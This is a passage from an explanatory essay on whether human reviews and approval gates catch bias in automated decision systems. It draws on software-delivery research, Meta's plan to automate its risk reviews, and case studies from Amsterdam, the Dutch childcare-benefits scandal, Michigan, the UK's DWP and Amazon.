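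Automatic monitoring can also be very fast. In their review, Nirujan and colleagues describe a system for detecting fraudulent messages, built by Reda and colleagues. It detected drift within 18 seconds, faster than any human reviewer could, while still answering each request in about a twentieth of a second. But after a drift alert, a person still has to find out what has changed and whether it harms anyone. The review also covers work by Leest and colleagues, who found that frequent alerts with no clear consequence lead some teams to ignore their monitoring or switch it off.

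Most of these designs have had little testing. Many of the 44 studies present a plan or a prototype, and few follow a system through long use in a real organisation. Records of developers' habits suggest that adoption is slow. According to the review, Foalem and colleagues found that developers rarely logged fairness results in 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Zampetti and colleagues found in 53,925 open-source projects that developers favoured simple tools for tracking experiments over tools for monitoring drift. A gate can't check results that nobody records, though public code may not resemble what banks or employers run internally.

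The program also applies only the definition of bias that someone gave it. Under New York City's method for scoring tools, the shortlisting model would pass with 0.92. A model that rejects people who have cared for a sick relative would pass a check on sex and ethnicity, unless someone had listed those people as a group. The main argument for keeping people involved is that a reviewer who reads rejected applications or talks to applicants can notice a kind of harm that no rule mentions.

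Nirujan and colleagues therefore favour selective human oversight, but they say it is still an open question when a system should refer a case to a person, which cases should come first and who should settle disagreements between reviewers. Human oversight was also among the concerns that the 44 studies covered least. The conclusions depend partly on which studies the researchers chose, and another team might have chosen a noticeably different set. When two of the researchers screened the full texts separately, their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They resolved the differences by discussion.

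### Does late approval make software safer?

Software companies were arguing about manual approval long before they worried about biased models. Many use a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that must approve changes before release, which makes it a gate in the sense used here. DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google Cloud, surveys people who work in software. Its *Streamlining change approval* concludes that requiring approval from such a board or a senior manager makes software delivery slower and less reliable.

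The best-known version of the finding is in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, which sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness* quotes. The book compares organisations on four measures:

- lead time, from a finished piece of code to its release
- how often the organisation releases changes
- how long it takes to restore service after a failure
- the share of changes that fail

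Organisations that required outside approval did worse on the first three measures, but the requirement showed no correlation with the share of failed changes. On these figures, the boards slowed work with no visible gain in safety, and the book calls them worse than having no approval process at all.

Records from British finance support the criticism. The Financial Conduct Authority, the industry's regulator, studied about a million changes to firms' software. Review boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and at some firms they rejected none in all of 2019, according to sysdesign-wiki's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that the regulator found the boards largely ineffective as a control, and that firms that released frequently tended to have more success with their changes.

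A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own that a review board is missing faults. If 5% of models have a serious fault, as in the earlier cost example, a perfect reviewer would still approve 95%. Developers may also prepare more carefully when they expect a review. A year without any rejections is stronger evidence. If a firm made 500 major changes that year, and each had an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance that all 500 were sound would be less than 1%. Unless the board sent some back informally, it probably missed something.

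Another objection to the survey result is that companies choose whether to have a board. Suppose boards halve the share of changes that fail. Companies with old, fragile systems might see 20% of their changes fail without a board and 10% with one, while companies with modern systems see 10% fail without one. If only the companies with fragile systems set up boards, both groups would report 10%, and a survey would find no correlation between boards and failures despite the boards' effect. Fragile systems could also explain part of the slowness of companies with boards, since changes to those systems need more testing.

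The measures are also poor at capturing bias. A change normally counts as failed if it breaks the service or someone has to repair or withdraw it soon after release. A model that shortlists 15% of women and 20% of men runs without an error message, so it would count as a success. The surveys therefore provide useful evidence about the delay a gate causes, but they provide almost none about how often a bias reviewer finds a fault. Lead time also includes testing and waiting for a release date, so it doesn't isolate the reviewer's share of the delay.

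A separate survey by the research firm Forrester, *The New Change Management*, suggests a less drastic remedy than abolishing approval. It found no link between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failures, but it did find a strong correlation between effective change management and availability. Respondents whose systems rarely fail may be more inclined to call their management effective. Still, the findings fit the earlier queue calculation, in which a reviewer who sees only the riskier half of the models does more good than one who sees them all.

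The restaurant chain Wendy's made a similar change, simplifying its approvals, and reported faster releases of higher quality. IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023), a conference talk about work with Google Cloud, describes the company's change advisory board as the main obstacle to delivery. This is the company's own account, and Wendy's modernised other things during the same period, so simpler approvals may not explain all of the improvement.

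DORA notes that regulators often require someone other than the author to approve a change. A colleague who checks the training data during the project could meet that requirement without creating a queue at the end. But that colleague may share the team's assumptions and can't yet see how recruiters will use the finished model. A late review is therefore still useful for a hiring system, but it should be short and cover what reviewers could not have checked earlier.

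### Meta's plan to automate its risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went much further in a plan that became public in May 2025. Before that, people had carried out nearly all of its reviews of privacy and "integrity", a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. According to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would verify that it had met these requirements before launch.

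heise online's *Internal documents* puts the share of reviews that Meta wanted to automate at up to 90%, with an exception for the European Union, where the law is stricter. In a statement to Fortune (2025), the company neither confirmed nor denied the details. It said that technology makes low-risk decisions more consistent and predictable, and that human experts still assess new or complex issues. It has also claimed, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, that language models are starting to outperform people in some policy areas.

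Two reviewers can judge the same product differently, and a minor change to a menu doesn't need a specialist. These are reasonable arguments for automating routine decisions. But the documents show that Meta was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to call minor. A former executive warned of higher risks in TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025).

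The design also has two weaknesses as a model for bias reviews. Like Canada's questionnaire, the AI system depends on the team's answers, so it can miss risks that the team overlooked. When the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements, nobody independent looks at the result. Microsoft avoids the second problem by using specialists from outside the project.

The authority to stop a launch matters as much as the ability to spot a risk. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a report that Meta's privacy teams might lose their say over delaying launches, which would leave them able to flag a risk but not to hold up the launch.

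The 2025 reports describe a plan, so they can't show whether launches became faster or more harm got through. A company with a similar system could find out by having people review a random sample of the automatic approvals without seeing the AI's verdict. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of the approved products had a serious problem, a sample of 90 would include none of them about one time in six, while a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the reviewers worked after launch, the sampling would delay nothing, but any faulty product they caught would already have reached users.

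### Coding agents and the number of changes to review

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little human help, make it easier to produce new versions of a model. That could lengthen the queue for human review, but the delivery studies above predate these agents, so they cannot show whether it has. *Accelerate* appeared in 2018, and the British figures on rejected changes are from 2019.

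Hiring shows how AI can increase a reviewer's workload. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed said that applicants now use AI to apply for more jobs, including jobs they are plainly unsuited to. Recruiters responded by using AI to filter the applications. Developers with coding agents could similarly increase a bias reviewer's workload if every new version requires approval. In the earlier queue example, where the reviewer is busy half the time, 60% more models would raise the average wait from five days to 20.

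The company can prevent this by reserving human review for changes that could affect who gets an interview, such as a new target, new training data or a different cut-off score. A redesigned menu would need no bias review, however many versions an agent produced. Small edits to the data processing would need review, because a single line of code can remove every applicant with a missing date of employment.

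Agents could also shorten each review by running the group comparisons and drafting the report. If that halved the reviewer's time per model, the wait would fall below two days despite the extra submissions. But the reviewer would then rely on an AI-written summary, as the recruiters did, and would need time to check at least some of the figures against the original data.

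## Projects in which human checks stopped a biased model or missed it

Few organisations release the project documents that can show what happens after a reviewer finds that a model is biased, and surveys of software delivery can't show this. Amsterdam released nearly everything about Smart Check, a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and then dropped it.

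### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

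In 2019 the city began designing a model to select applicants for investigation in place of the caseworker. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. But they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could still learn the investigators' prejudices.

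The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop it in March 2022. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the model was out of proportion to the problem. It had no power to stop the project, and the developers carried on after removing age and several other features.

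In May 2022 Amsterdam's analysts ran the city's welfare fraud model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

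The city then measured the same errors in its caseworkers' selections, which organisations rarely do. Caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

How unfair the model was, and to whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
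| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Flags on Dutch citizens were more often wrong, although every other measure was worse for foreigners. The city decided to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants so that the burden of needless investigations would be spread evenly.

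A model could pass the city's test on that measure and still be more likely to flag an innocent foreigner than an innocent Dutch citizen. The figures imply that 53.0% of the Dutch applicants and 40.3% of the others had nothing to investigate. If a corrected model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would pass the test. But among people with nothing to investigate, it would flag 15 / 53.0 = 28% of the Dutch citizens and 15 / 40.3 = 37% of the others.

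### How the bias changed between the test and the pilot

The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Suppose past investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of those 60 counts as 0.83 of a person and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants counts as 1.25, the non-Western group has a weighted total of 50 people with problems and 50 without. The Western group reaches the same split when the 40 with problems are weighted at 1.25 and the other 60 at 0.83, so the model can no longer learn that nationality predicts a problem.

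On the test data, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. The developers did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found the gap later.

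In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than foreigners. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at choosing whom to investigate.

There were probably too many investigations because the cut-off score suited the training cases but was too low for applicants as a whole. Past investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all applicants. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher cut-off would have solved this, but that the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

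Chance may have contributed to the gap. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference means it wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the probability falls to about one in 30. The standard for a wrong flag may also have shifted, because a flag counts as wrong when staff find nothing to investigate, and the city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective.

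Accounts of the pilot differ. Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform on the city's work, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports, which wrote tests for the city to run on the real data, found that performance had got worse. It adds that the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers' selection because the model had replaced it. The city could have compared them if it had left a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

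The pilot also included case review. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the national register of algorithms, lists three employees who had to act before an applicant could lose money. One checked whether the application warranted an investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision. Staff also received training and written instructions about automation bias. These steps could prevent a wrongful rejection, but an applicant cleared by the second employee had already gone through a needless investigation.

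### Who stopped it

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, although the team had wanted about another 12 months to improve the model. The city council, which had first heard of the pilot the month it was due to start, endorsed his decision in April 2024.

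The decision was effective because Groot Wassink was outside the team and had the authority to end the project, and because the city required evidence that the model did not discriminate. An inconclusive result was therefore enough to stop the project. If the city had let models continue until someone proved them unfair, the team would probably have had its extra year.

The checks were slow and fairly expensive. The project ran for about four years, and the city estimated its cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Much of that came after the Participation Council's objection. But the council had objected to scoring applicants at all, and the city couldn't have learned from its advice that a correction that worked on old applications would fail on new ones. The city could learn that only from the pilot, which meant investigating real people. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts similarly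 says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

Dropping the model did not make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers whose bias it had measured. The city has postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

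Amsterdam was so careful partly because of a risk model that the Dutch tax authority had used from 2013 to select childcare-benefit claims for checks. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official reviewed the claims with the highest scores but received no explanation for them, and so could look for faults in a family's paperwork but not in how the model had scored the claim.

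Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over this in 2021. The model didn't cause all of this harm, because fraud teams also selected families by other means, and officials demanded back a whole year's benefits for small mistakes such as a missing signature.

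Several later human checks also failed. Judges upheld the repayment demands for years. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but parents, a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament had to work persistently to bring about a parliamentary inquiry, which reported in December 2020. The inquiry blamed the courts and parliament as well as ministers and the tax authority. All these people reviewed cases or rules, but apparently none had figures comparing how the model treated Dutch and foreign parents.

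### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency decided most fraud cases without human review. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS software looked for discrepancies between claims and employers' records and sent the claimants a questionnaire. If they didn't answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud by itself. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. The agency then demanded that those found guilty repay their benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

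The state falsely accused about 40,000 people. The agency later reviewed the decisions and found that 85% of some 40,000 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018. Where a person had some part in the decision, 44% of about 22,600 findings were wrong.

The difference suggests that people caught some errors, but the agency did not assign cases at random, and employees may have handled different kinds of claim. Even if the employees' involvement explains the whole difference, a procedure that is wrong in 44% of its fraud findings is a poor safeguard. The figures also don't cover ethnicity or sex, so they show that Michigan made errors on a large scale but not whether those errors fell more heavily on some groups.

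Claimants and their lawyers, not the agency's own staff, exposed the problem. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. A right to object had offered little protection, because people who never saw the questionnaire didn't know there was anything to object to.

### The UK model and its human final decision

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews cases more carefully. It uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An advance covers the five-week wait for the first payment. The department was already testing the model in July 2022, when OECD's *DWP's AI Fraud Detection System Risks Unfair Denial of Universal Credit Benefits* (2022) reported that the department had admitted the model might flag some legitimate claims.

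According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee who checks a request doesn't see a risk score and isn't told that a model selected it. Withholding this information is a stronger defence against automation bias than a warning in a manual, because the employee has no advice to follow. The department also mixes in control cases, which lets analysts compare how often staff find fraud among high-risk requests and among the controls.

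But hiding the score can't correct a biased selection. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of older applicants and 5% of younger ones, and an employee reviews and clears them all. Nobody wrongly loses an advance, but older applicants still face extra checks twice as often, and those checks may delay the advance when they have little money.

The department's own analysts did find a disparity. Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* reports that DWP had tested for fairness several times since at least July 2023. Each test found that the model and the human follow-up together were more likely to flag some groups incorrectly. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. With many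 thousands of claims, even a small gap can be statistically significant, so the finding doesn't show how many people were affected.

DWP concluded that there were no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. Booth (2024), in the Guardian article *Revealed*, reported that DWP based this assurance partly on a person still making the final decision. That argument is weak because the tests that found the disparities had already included the human follow-up. Booth also reported that the department had not yet tested for bias by race or sex.

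The reviewers had found a problem and decided that it didn't require them to stop, but outsiders could not judge that decision. The department at first withheld the results, saying that fraudsters might learn how the model worked, according to *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity later obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has since criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning. In response, the department promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to the charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

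Recent figures are still hard to get. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and stated that no such model refers claims "directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true because a review of whether a claim is accurate isn't formally a fraud investigation, though the distinction may not matter much to a claimant whom the model wrongly selects.

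### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known case in hiring is an Amazon experiment that Reuters revealed in 2018. From 2014 a team built a model that rated job applicants from one to five stars, trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. The model marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". By 2015 the company knew that the model was unfair to women applying for technical jobs. Engineers neutralised the terms they had found but couldn't guarantee that other terms would not bias the ratings. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

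Reuters reported that Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Either way, people noticed the bias by examining the model rather than individual CVs.

The table compares the five projects.

| Project | Human check on single cases | Who exposed the problem | Time in use | People affected |
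|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Three employees in turn | City analysts; reporters found the gap for parents | One pilot of a few months | Nearly 1,600 applications scored |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials who saw no reasons for the score | Parents, a lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and politicians | About six years | Nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused, not all because of the model |
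| Michigan | None in most cases | Claimants and their lawyers | 22 months | About 40,000 people wrongly accused |
| UK advances | Employees who don't see the score | The department's analysts; a charity made it public | On trial by 2022 | Unknown |
| Amazon | Recruiters, in a limited role | The company itself | Experimental | Unknown |

In Amsterdam, at Amazon and in the UK, the organisation's own staff found the bias by examining the model's results as a whole. Only Amsterdam and Amazon then abandoned the model. In the Netherlands and Michigan, the people harmed had to report the problem themselves, which took longer and left far more people in debt.

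### The parliamentary committee on human oversight

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining such safeguards and published its conclusions in September 2026. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), finds that having a human in the loop is not enough to make human involvement meaningful. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) explains the underlying standard, which is that reviewers should have enough knowledge and independence to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output.

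Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time they have. The Dutch officials lacked the information they needed. DWP's employees are protected from the influence of a score, but they decide only the requests that reach them and have no say in whom the model selects.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also warns that people often don't know AI is affecting them, which makes it hard for them to seek a remedy. UK law mostly applies once an organisation starts using a system, and regulators have no power to test one beforehand or block its release. The committee recommends compulsory disclosure and, for high-risk systems, approval before use. The government missed its deadline to reply, according to Privacy International's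 *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

Since February 2026, people in the UK subject to a significant, fully automated decision have had rights much like those in Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, along with a right to information about the decision. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. An authority can therefore remove these rights by adding a reviewer, and if the reviewer is ineffective, the applicant has less protection than under full automation.

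Huq argues that an older rule can fill part of the gap. In the 1976 *Tameside* case, about a minister who overruled a local council's plans for its schools, the judges held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the necessary information. Huq would apply this to AI, so officials who rely heavily on a system's recommendation would have to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. Some case reviewers would then need to use reviews of the system, since a benefits officer can't test a model alone.

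However, a court will uphold a claim only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough on authorities where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt, because the more an official depends on a model, the more important information about that model becomes.

### Why cases can't give a failure rate

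A single well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible. In Amsterdam, a correction for bias worked in testing but failed in use, and the analysis missed a group nobody had thought to include. A company can check whether its own procedure has the same weaknesses.

The cases can't show how often human checks fail, because only some projects become public. Suppose 100 organisations each build a biased model, and reviewers stop 60 and miss 40. If journalists report four misses and one success, checks appear to fail in 80% of cases, twice the true rate. If six organisations publicise a success and only one miss becomes public, checks appear to fail in about 14%. More press reports wouldn't help unless somebody knew how likely successes and misses each were to be reported.

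Lists of incidents have the same problem. The OECD drew its entry about the UK model from a press article, so a count of such entries partly measures what newspapers covered. An organisation that never tests its models produces no evidence that they are biased. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam looks bad in public largely because it tested its model for bias and opened the results to reporters.

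In hindsight, the Participation Council's warning seems farsighted because the pilot failed. Advisory bodies may also have opposed models that turned out to be fairer than the people they replaced, but nobody would write a long investigation about those. A manager therefore can't judge from these cases how seriously to take the next objection. Four of the five cases also concern benefits rather than hiring, and in three of those the model flagged people as suspicious.

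Audits of working systems avoid some of these problems, but they are scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes how little evidence there is on public-sector AI in use, and examines five years of decisions at a public employment agency, which gives rates for that agency alone. Estimating how often checks catch bias across many agencies would require a list of projects made before their outcomes were known. The Dutch algorithm register comes close, since it includes systems in development and systems no longer in use. Researchers could randomly select entries for models still in development and follow each one until it is released or abandoned, although they would miss unregistered projects.
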